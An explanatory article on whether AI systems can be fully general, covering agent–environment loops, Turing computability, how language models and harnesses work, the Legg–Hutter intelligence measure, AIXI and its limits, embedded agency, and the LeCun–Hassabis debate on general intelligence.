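# Whether an AI system can be fully general, and what limits the ones in use

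## Agents, models and deployed systems

The wider the range of tasks an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or learn to do, the more general it is. Since the 1930s, mathematicians have studied idealised machines with unlimited memory and time, and have proved that there are problems none of them can solve. Engineers build particular systems, each a neural network with its own training history, running on certain chips and with access to some tools but not others. A claim about what AI can do may concern the idealised machines or a particular system, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the other.

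### The loop of observation and action

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything it acts on and receives observations from. The environment sends an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the next observation reflects whatever the action changed. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), write this history as o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where o is an observation, r is a reward and a is an action. Formally, the agent is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next action. The reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. Rewards can be used to set the agent a goal without explaining it in language, much as a trainer teaches a dog with treats.

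Their example is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The action is 0, 1 or 2, the observation is how the coins fall, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best strategy is to guess 1 every round. If the coins are loaded, the best guess can change. For example, 2 becomes the better guess once each coin lands heads more than two times in three. A good agent would notice this after enough rounds and switch.

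This scheme doesn't specify what the agent consists of or where it ends. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually outside the agent, and so are a person's muscles. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, since one can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. People can also draw the boundary in different places for different purposes. A driver's actions might be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, or decisions about where to go.

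People can draw the boundary between an agent and its environment in different places, which causes a good deal of confusion about language models. The agent can be defined as the neural network alone, with the software around it and any robot arm as part of its environment, or as the network, software and arm together. A claim about what "the agent" can do may be true under one definition and false under the other.

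### What "computable" means

Under the intuitive definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a task is computable if someone can specify a sequence of instructions that completes it when a machine carries them out. But what counts as an instruction depends on the machine. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing avoided this problem by describing one very simple machine and studying what it could do. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At each step it reads one square. Its state and what it reads determine what it writes there, which way it moves, and which state it enters next. The table of these rules is the machine's program.

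The machine can add two numbers using only a few simple operations. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four 1s, a single 0, and five 1s. Each number is written with one extra 1 so that zero also leaves a mark. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right until it reaches the 0, and replaces it with a 1. Then it returns to the left end and erases one more 1. This leaves eight 1s, which represent 7.

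Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that for any computable problem there is some Turing machine that computes it. If the thesis is true, no computer will ever solve a problem that has been proven unsolvable by Turing machines. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol, such as 0, when given its description. The proof rules out a single method that works for every machine, but the answer is easy to find for many individual machines.

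A proof that something *is* computable doesn't show that a real computer could compute it. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so some computable functions might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. This matters for descriptions of agents that do well across all computable environments, such as AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run. An environment is computable if a Turing machine could produce its responses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, which would make the whole physical world computable, and notes that this assumption is widely accepted, though some dispute it.

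### Weights, tokens and the context window

A model is a trained neural network by itself, meaning its weights and the function they compute. The weights are numbers, and large models have billions of them. The architecture, which in most language models is a design called the transformer, determines how the network combines the weights with an input. Basic training sets the weights by running the network on a piece of text, measuring how badly it predicted what came next, adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this over an enormous collection of text. Later stages of training typically reward outputs that people prefer or that pass some check.

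Language models read and write tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph.

A model's context window is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, accepted up to 1 million tokens, five times the previous version's limit, and could write up to 128,000, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. The size of a window is a poor guide to how much of it a model can use. VentureBeat describes "context rot", the decline in performance as a conversation grows. On a test of retrieving details from very long texts, Anthropic reported a score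 of 76% for Opus 4.6 and 18.5% for its earlier Sonnet 4.5.

The model retains nothing between calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bare model as a "stateless text-completion engine". It appears to remember a conversation because the surrounding software puts earlier text back into the context window. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights unless someone trains it further.

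### One set of weights in three settings

Companies offer the same model in several forms. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in its chat apps and through a programming interface, and also updated Claude Code, its software development tool, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. More recently, researchers have connected later models to robots.

In a chat window, the software sends the conversation so far to the model, the model returns text, and a person reads it. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single call like this, with no action on the outside world, as a degenerate case of an agent. Even here, the software does more than relay text. The Claude apps, for example, began to summarise the earlier parts of a long conversation so that it could continue instead of hitting a limit, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus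 4.5 With Improved Coding and Agent Capabilities* (2025).

In a coding tool, the model also receives descriptions of actions it can request, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a command. It writes a request in an agreed format, and the software carries it out, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Most language-model agents run some version of this loop, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026). The model itself only produces text. Engineers call the software that acts on this text a harness. The harness also supplies the model's inputs and stores its notes.

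*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness called Agent2Act and uses it to connect four commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to simulated robots. The researchers also tried Astra on a real robot. At each turn, the model receives camera images, the measured position of the arm and gripper, and a short history of earlier attempts and their effects. It can also request a depth reading. It then proposes target positions for the gripper and describes the expected result. The harness checks whether the arm can reach those positions. If not, it returns the reason and the model tries again. Otherwise, it converts the proposal into robot commands, runs them for a limited time and returns new images. The benchmark measures success independently of whether the model reports that it has finished, which is sensible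 because a robot can fail to pick up a cup even when the command is valid.

In all three settings the model has the same weights and turns a context into an output. Its affordances differ between settings. These are the opportunities to act that its surroundings provide, such as a tool, an account or a robot arm. A deployed system is the model together with its hardware, harness, tools, devices and permissions, and people usually observe the successes and failures of the whole system.

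The terms are still unsettled. Many engineers use the formula "agent = model + harness", which *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces to a series of articles by Trivedy for the software company LangChain in early 2026. The formula is handy, but it leaves out the chips, the robot arm and the law. It also reserves the word "agent" for the combination, while in the older theory anything that observes and acts is an agent. "Harness" also has other meanings. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out that in machine learning it has long meant a suite of tests for models, and that programmers were writing "test harnesses" well before generative AI.

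A statement about a system's capability, or what it can achieve, therefore has to name the conditions. Huang and colleagues ran three of their models at high reasoning effort, but ran Google's Gemini 4 Argon at medium effort because it responded too slowly at high effort for a large batch of tests. They acknowledge that comparisons with Argon reflect the setting as well as the model.

### Making "can it do X?" answerable

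The question "can it do X?" bundles together at least seven others.

1. Is X computable? If no procedure for X exists, no computer will carry it out. This is a matter of mathematics.
2. Can this machine compute it in time? A chip has a certain speed and a certain amount of memory, and many tasks have a deadline. Physics sets outer bounds here, including the speed of light and a minimum energy cost for erasing information, although Genewein and colleagues caution that practical limits may lie well inside them.
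3. Can the architecture express it? Expressivity is the set of functions that an architecture can compute under some setting of its weights. If X is outside that set, further training of the same network will not help.
4. Did training install it? Suitable weights may exist without the training procedure having found them, perhaps because nothing in the data called for them.
5. Does the harness bring it out? A model that could repair a faulty program will probably fail if the harness never supplies the file with the fault in it.
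6. Do the devices allow it? A robot cannot thread a needle with a gripper built for boxes.
7. Do the rules allow it? A permission is a rule, technical or legal, about which affordances a system may use. An account without access to the payroll is a technical case, and a law that reserves a decision for a doctor is a legal one.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for their bank balance and it cannot answer. Its chip, architecture and training are more than adequate for the task. It fails because nothing connects it to the bank, or because the bank does not permit the connection, and a different contract could quickly change that. But no contract could provide a program that decides, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever print a 0, because no such program can exist. These two failures support very different predictions, and the main use of the list is to identify which kind of limit is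 responsible for a failure. Some limits call for better chips or more training, others for new software or a change in the rules.

A failure at one stage does not settle the questions about all the later ones. *RoboHarness* (Qu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) starts from the premise that models which combine vision and language cannot reason reliably about positions in three dimensions, but can mark a spot on an object in a picture with reasonable accuracy. In its harness, the model marks a point on, say, the handle of a cup. Ordinary software then follows the point from frame to frame, looks up its distance in a depth image and returns its position in space. The model specifies a geometric relation, for instance that a fingertip should meet the marked point, and the software works out how to move the arm. The deployed system therefore has the coordinates it needs, even though no one retrained the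 model and it still lacks a reliable sense of depth.

A tool can make up for a limit in the architecture in the same way. A context window is finite, but a harness can store notes in a database and put them back into the context when they are relevant. A network that cannot carry out a long calculation in one pass can write a short program and have a computer run it. Stored notes help only if something retrieves the right ones, though, and the use of tools also depends on answers further down the list. If a rule forbids running code, for example, the system cannot do the long calculation this way. Uncomputable problems are the only limit that tools cannot get around, because the same proof applies to any tool that is itself a computer.

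### Doing a task and learning to do it

What an agent "can" do also depends on how long it has to learn. *Universal Intelligence* includes the psychologist H. Woodrow's definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Legg and Hutter use it to ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do much less, is as intelligent as an adult. They see this as a question of whether the agent must handle the task immediately, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. Immediate success may reflect experience more than intelligence, and eventual success may take very little intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible solutions sometimes works. They settle on the ability to learn and adapt as fast as the problem permits as the mark of intelligence.

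"Learning" can mean quite different things for a language model. A model can pick something up from its context without any change to its weights. Huang and colleagues mention an earlier project, RoboICL, in which a frozen copy of GPT-6 Astra used demonstrations and a record of previous interactions to produce numerical commands for a robot arm. What a model learns this way lasts only as long as the harness keeps supplying the text. Further training changes the weights and, strictly speaking, produces a different model. What an architecture and its training procedure could learn from scratch, given suitable data, is a question about a design rather than any existing model.

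The distinction affects comparisons with ideal agents such as AIXI. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues argue that it should be compared with an architecture and training algorithm together, scored on average over a whole lifetime of learning. Comparing AIXI with a finished model would require first giving AIXI the model's training data.

"General capability" means success over a very wide range of tasks, but a claim of generality is incomplete unless it specifies the range and whether the system must do those tasks now or only be able to learn them. Showing that today's model fails at a task does not refute the claim that the same design could learn it. The dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether general intelligence exists is partly about the difference between what a system can do now and what it could learn.

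## The ideal general agent: universal intelligence and AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an agent that learns and plans in any computable environment with no prior knowledge of it. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as an upper limit and a precise statement of what "fully general" could mean. How much we can learn about real systems from this limit depends on how AIXI is defined.

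### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter begin with an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* turns this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence, also known as its Legg–Hutter score. E is the set of all computable environments that give at most 1 unit of reward in total. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a fixed universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other Turing machine, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

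The cap on total reward removes the need to choose how much early rewards count relative to late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on that weighting, and Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to include a parameter for it. With the cap in place, each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time, and the formula adds them up.

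The more pattern something has, the lower its K. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it. For a long string of coin flips, the shortest program is almost always about as long as the string itself. In the formula, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30.

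The preference for simple worlds is a form of Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. People reject it because a simpler rule works, and 10 is the correct answer on intelligence tests. Some preference of this kind is unavoidable because, by the No Free Lunch theorem, every method has the same average score when all possible problems count equally.

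The score rewards breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do superbly in one fairly complex environment and fail nearly everywhere else, so its score would be very low. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one. They leave open whether a person would outscore some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling human senses.

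### From prediction to action

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. Its construction has three steps.

Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964. It is based on a universal machine running a random program, with each bit chosen by a coin flip. Any particular program of length ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ), so the chance that the machine's output begins with a given string is the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all the programs whose output begins that way. This is Solomonoff's prior. The method predicts the next symbol by comparing the probabilities of the possible continuations. It works very well in theory. If a predictor that already knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a number of the order of √E.

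In the second step, each candidate program receives the agent's actions and produces observations and rewards, which makes it a complete hypothesis about the world. The agent starts with all such programs and gives shorter ones more weight. It discards any program that makes a wrong prediction, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. This is Bayesian updating in its simplest form. Noisy worlds need no special treatment, because a mixture of deterministic programs can represent them.

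Planning is the third step. AIXI looks ahead to the end of its life and works backwards through every possible future. Where the next move is its own, it takes the action with the highest value. Where the next move belongs to the environment, it averages over the possible responses, using the current weights. The procedure is called expectimax, and it resembles a chess program's search with an average in place of the opponent's best reply. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

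aₖ := arg max_aₖ Σ_oₖrₖ … max_aₘ Σ_oₘrₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

In round k, the agent takes the action aₖ that maximises expected reward from that round to the final round m. The last sum runs over the programs q that reproduce the entire history of observations and rewards when given the agent's actions. The alternating "max" and "Σ" represent the agent's look-ahead over future rounds.

### A machine with two buttons

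In a small invented example, an agent has ten presses on a machine with a left and a right button. It considers only three programs that might describe the machine, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which scale to probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 so that they add up to 1. Under all three programs, the left button gives a reward of 0.5 at the start. The agent can either press left ten times or try the right button first and then do whatever looks best.

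| World | Probability | Total if it tries right first | Total if it only presses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: right pays nothing | 4/7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| B: right pays 1 | 2/7 | 10 | 5 |
| C: right pays nothing and breaks the machine for good | 1/7 | 0 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 5.43 | 5 |

Pressing the right button has the higher average reward, so the agent presses it. If it receives 1, it discards A and C and presses right for the rest of its life. If it receives nothing, it discards B, and the probabilities of A and C rise to 4/5 and 1/5. It then presses left. A reward of 0.5 shows that it is in A, and no reward shows that it is in C, where no action earns a reward.

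Nobody programmed the agent to be curious. It explores because the information is worth more than the expected loss. With a life of only three presses, trying the right button would yield 1.43 on average against 1.5 for staying with the left, and the agent would leave it alone. AIXI does the same calculation with infinitely many programs. (The totals here exceed the cap of 1 in the Legg–Hutter score, but dividing every payment by ten would fix this without changing any decision.)

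### What the proofs establish

The agent made the best choice given what it knew, even though it would have done better never to touch the right button in two of the three worlds, including the most probable one. The central theorem about AIXI also concerns average performance. According to Genewein and colleagues, no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may still do better in any particular environment.

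*Universal Intelligence* gives a grimmer example. A man repeatedly points to a $10 note, asks a player "yes or no?", and hands over the note if the answer is yes. After twelve rounds, any sensible player says yes again, but this time the man pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived.

Later work has undermined stronger claims for AIXI. One early result was that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, even a policy of pressing the same button forever. The property therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent.

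AIXI also may not eventually find the best behaviour. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. *Universal Intelligence* reported in 2007 that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent could. In 2015, Leike and Hutter concluded that, without further assumptions about the reference machine, no one can say that AIXI succeeds even in every bandit problem, a standard exercise in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the later one reads as a correction.

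### What the ideal takes for granted

AIXI's definition ignores the computation needed to choose an action. In the two-button machine, two actions and three possible payments per round give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible ten-round histories, and AIXI would check each of them against every program.

It also assumes that the agent can survive while it learns from scratch. AIXI remembers its whole history perfectly, but starts with essentially no knowledge of our world and would have to learn to see, speak and move. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and concludes that it would need a teacher at first, because otherwise "it would simply run out of battery".

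*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) models the agent and its environment as two Turing machines that share an input tape and an output tape, and each has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The environment can therefore withhold reward from AIXI forever, as world C does, but it cannot erase AIXI's memory or slow down its calculations. Physical agents lack this protection. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that they depend on their environment for resources, and that the environment can spy on, manipulate and damage them.

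Finally, someone has to choose the sets of possible observations and actions before the first round, and AIXI is the best agent for those sets. Legg and Hutter consider it a strength that their definition reduces all sensors and actuators to communication channels, because it can then cover any kind of machine. But this also means the definition doesn't measure how good those channels are.

Suppose AIXI's only output is one bit per minute, which switches a lamp on or off in an empty room. In an hour it can choose among 2⁶⁰ patterns, more than a billion billion, and it will choose whichever earns the most reward. But none of these patterns can lift a cup, so a simple robot with an arm and a fixed routine could clear a table when AIXI could not.

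If a person in the room watched the lamp and was willing to help, AIXI could learn a code and ask for the cup through the same channel. At five bits per letter, a request of 20 letters would take 100 minutes. If AIXI could only ever send one bit, even a helpful listener would get no more than one yes or no. In the game of two fair coins, AIXI would do no better than anyone else who always guesses one head, because intelligence doesn't improve the odds.

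Maximal universal intelligence implies that a system makes the best use, on average, of whatever observations and actions it has, but it doesn't imply that a deployed system can do everything.

### Can anything compute it, or come close?

The oldest complaint about AIXI is that it is incomputable. Hutter replied in 2012 that it is at least "limit-computable", meaning that some program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody may be able to tell when it has settled. One could stop such a program at any time and use its latest guess, and a faster computer would generally get further through the series.

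Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, found that this claim does not hold for the standard version of AIXI with an endless future. One obstacle is that two actions can have exactly equal value. Either will do, but a program that only refines its estimates may never establish that they are equal. The other obstacle is the original definition of value for an endless future, which ignores rewards earned in a world that later stops.

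Two changes remove these obstacles and make AIXI limit-computable. The agent may accept any action within a small margin ε of the best, and value is redefined to count rewards whether or not the world continues. Hutter's one-line formula uses a fixed, finite lifetime. In that case, the version with a margin is also limit-computable, but the 2015 bounds don't settle whether exact AIXI is. The 2012 claim was therefore too broad, but a claim close to it holds.

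Limit-computability is a much weaker property than computability, and no version of exact AIXI is computable. Suppose a program P did compute AIXI's actions. Someone could then write an environment that contains a copy of P, gives no reward as long as the agent does what P would do, and gives a reward of 1 in every round from the first deviation onwards. This environment is computable because P is, so AIXI gives it some positive weight w. An agent that runs P receives no reward, and as it learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, the value it expects from continuing to follow P falls towards zero. The value it expects from deviating is always at least w. At some point following P is worth less than w, so AIXI must deviate. But P computes AIXI's actions, so AIXI can never deviate from P. This contradiction means that P cannot exist.

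A second response is to build a weaker agent, such as Hutter's AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps. It is provably at least as good, in a technical sense, as any other agent within those bounds. Its computing time is of the order of t · 2^l, because there are about 2^l programs within the length limit.

If AIXItl's length limit l is 100 bits, about enough to store the words "Hello, world", there are 2¹⁰⁰ programs of that length, or roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a million steps each, running them all would take about 10³⁶ steps. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need some 40 billion years, around three times the age of the universe, and each additional bit would double the time. By comparison, a neural network with a billion weights stored at 16 bits each occupies 16 billion bits. AIXItl is a computable version of the ideal, but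 it is completely impractical to run. This motivates a different ideal, bounded optimality, which is the best program that a given machine can actually run.

Hutter describes a looser approximation that does run, called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the set of all programs with a family of models from data compression, and plans by sampling possible futures with a technique from computer Go. The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. In 2012 this was evidence that the theory could guide practice. But these environments are tiny, and Genewein and colleagues still consider the approximations impractical. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine.

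### The choice of reference machine

K(μ) depends on the language the programs are written in. A world that takes 10 bits to describe on one universal machine might take 500 on another. This matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a constant. A predictor with a poorly suited machine therefore makes only a limited number of extra mistakes.

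An agent may not recover, because its beliefs also determine what it tries. In the two-button example, a different machine could give the 1-bit program to C, the world where the right button is fatal, and the 3-bit program to A. C would then have a probability of 4/7 and A only 1/7. Trying the right button would yield 3.5 on average over ten presses, against 5 for staying with the left, and a longer life would not change the decision. The agent would therefore press left forever and learn nothing, because the left button gives 0.5 in all three worlds. If it were actually in world B, it would forgo half its possible reward.

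Leike and Hutter prove a general version of this, which they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, they construct a legitimate universal prior that gives great weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it departs from it. AIXI will then follow the policy unless the expected reward from following it is already close to zero. A companion result, the indifference prior, concerns agents with a finite lifetime. The universal machine that defines this prior scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before the environment receives them, so every action looks equally good. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural: all its programs must be longer than the agent's lifetime, and the construction fails if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*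 (2016) also describes a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

The Legg–Hutter score has the same problem. Changing the reference machine can push any computable policy's score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and can push AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum if AIXI keeps its old prior. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective". They allow that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard, but only relative to a choice of machine. Nobody has found a machine that is uniquely natural.

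One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. This would rescue it in world B but ruin it in world C, so extra exploration is safe only where mistakes are reversible. Genewein and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of collecting as much data as possible from sources that people care about and training a predictor on it. The resulting system is also biased, but its bias comes from the world in which it will operate. This also partly answers a related criticism, that an average over all computable worlds is a strange measure of machines that will only ever act in this one.

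### An agent inside its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) raise a different objection by contrasting two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and has no clear input and output channels. She is smaller than her world and cannot store a full model of it. She can reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same material as everything around her.

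AIXI assumes that its true environment is among its hypotheses, all of which are computable programs. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of these hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself, or a second AIXI, as part of its environment.

An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can have trouble with even a simple choice. For example, an agent that wants as much money as possible may take either $5 or $10. If it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $10, then taking the $5 has probability zero, and the usual formula for what would happen in that case divides zero by zero. An agent that reasons by formal proof can do worse. One such agent takes the $5 if it can prove that this brings in more than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time, it finds a proof that the $10 would be worth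 nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof contains no error, since in logic the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant derive this from Löb's theorem, which concerns systems that reason about their own proofs. AIXI avoids the problem only because it is defined as being outside the world.

The most developed reply is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter (2025). Its agent predicts its own actions along with its observations. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that contains the agent, so evidence about itself is also evidence about others like it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Classical game theory recommends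 betrayal even against an exact copy of oneself, but the embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

For this to work, the true universe has to be among the hypotheses even when it contains other such agents. Meulemans and colleagues ensure this with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. This fills the gap in AIXI's list of worlds and lets several ideal agents predict one another consistently. But weighing every computable universe still takes far more computation than Emmy, as a physical part of one, could supply, so the reply resolves the objection about self-reference but not the one about size.

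### Pretraining as an approximation

Engineers developed large language models with little help from this theory. But Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that pretraining, the basic training in which a model learns to predict text, approximates universal compression with limited resources, and that the approximation improves with scale.

Pretraining minimises the log loss, which links prediction to compression. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gives 1/1,024, the loss is 10 bits. An ideal code based on the model's predictions would need the same number of bits to store the token. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it well, and to compress varied text it must learn the regularities that produced the text. Solomonoff's predictor is the extreme case, since it draws on every computable regularity. Hutter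 had used this connection much earlier as the basis for a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia.

Prediction alone doesn't make an agent. Genewein and colleagues cite work showing that, in principle, most of what AIXI needs can come from its predictor. Following AIXI, one would then add explicit planning, for example by using extra computation to search before each action. They see this as some theoretical support for the conjecture that pretraining followed by further training can go a long way towards general intelligence.

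The arguments of Genewein and colleagues require a network expressive enough to represent the right predictor and a training procedure powerful enough to find it. It is an open question whether today's harnesses amount to the planning that the theory calls for, and how far models learn to plan implicitly when trainers reward them for results. Today's models are still clearly weak at continual learning, tasks with very long contexts and robust planning. Genewein and colleagues describe their arguments as "neither complete nor conclusive" and do not rule out a fundamental flaw in the current approach.

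AIXI learns from the consequences of its own actions, while a pretrained model learns mostly from records of what other people wrote and did. Genewein and colleagues note elsewhere that watching others can leave out the causal information a decision-maker needs. In the two-button world, a model trained on a million transcripts of people pressing left would learn to predict the next press almost perfectly, but would learn nothing about the right button.

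## Whether a finite system can be general

AIXI can learn in every computable world only because its definition ignores how much time and memory computing takes. People and AI systems have limited time and memory, and researchers disagree about whether anything with those limits can be called general. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued about this in public.

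### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the phrase makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is highly specialised. His main evidence is chess. Good play requires searching a huge tree of possible moves, and the brain lacks the speed and memory to do this. He considers people's belief in their own generality an illusion. In an earlier Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) a misnomer because human intelligence is specialised.

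Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well across all computable environments. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that the human brain and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

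Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, gave a longer reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny confusing two abilities, because they think people have neither. They consider it far from obvious that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they argue, its finite memory, time and attention restrict it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and people feel general only because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

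Two things therefore need checking: how much a system gains from being approximately a Turing machine, and whether the problems outside the sliver matter.

### What a universal machine can learn

A machine is Turing-complete if it can run any program, given unlimited time and memory. Researchers have proved that transformers are Turing-complete under certain assumptions. A person with a pencil and enough paper is too, since they can follow a Turing machine's rules by hand. No physical machine has unlimited memory, so real ones are Turing-complete only until they run out of it.

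Turing-completeness alone doesn't establish Hassabis's claim that a general system can *learn* anything computable. A home computer from 1982 is Turing-complete apart from its limited memory, and nobody would call it a general intelligence. It can run any program that fits in that memory, but someone has to write the program first. A learner has to find the program from its observations, which is much harder.

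No computer program is fully general in the literal sense. Suppose a program L reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and always outputs a prediction for the next digit. Someone can write a second program that runs L on the digits so far and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, because L is, and L gets every digit wrong no matter how long it runs or how much memory it has. Another program could learn this sequence easily, but it would fail on a different sequence built the same way. The proof that no program can compute AIXI uses the same method.

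A person who would never discover a method for extracting cube roots can still follow one after a teacher explains it. Similarly, for any computable task there is presumably some data, even if it is only a full written description of the method, that would enable a person or a good enough model to do the task with enough time and memory. This weaker claim is probably close to what Hassabis meant. It describes an impressive kind of generality, though the teacher must do much of the work.

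The sequence that defeats L is also very artificial, because generating it requires running a full copy of L. The weather does not run a copy of the model that forecasts it, but an opponent in a game might run a copy of the model they are playing against if they had its weights.

### No Free Lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the No Free Lunch theorems. David Wolpert proved one about learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one about search in 1997. According to the search theorem, every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible functions with equal weight.

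A world with only three points, a, b and c, shows why. A function gives each point the label 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 functions. A learner sees the labels of a and b and has to guess the label of c. One learner, Copy, guesses that c has the same label as b, and another, Contrary, guesses that it has the opposite label.

| Labels of a, b, c | Copy guesses | Contrary guesses | Who is right |
|---|---|---|---|
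| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Copy |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrary |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrary |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Copy |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | Copy |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | Contrary |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | Contrary |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Copy |

Any learner guesses c correctly for four of the eight functions. For each pair of labels for a and b, exactly two functions fit, one with c = 0 and one with c = 1, so any guess is right for one of the two.

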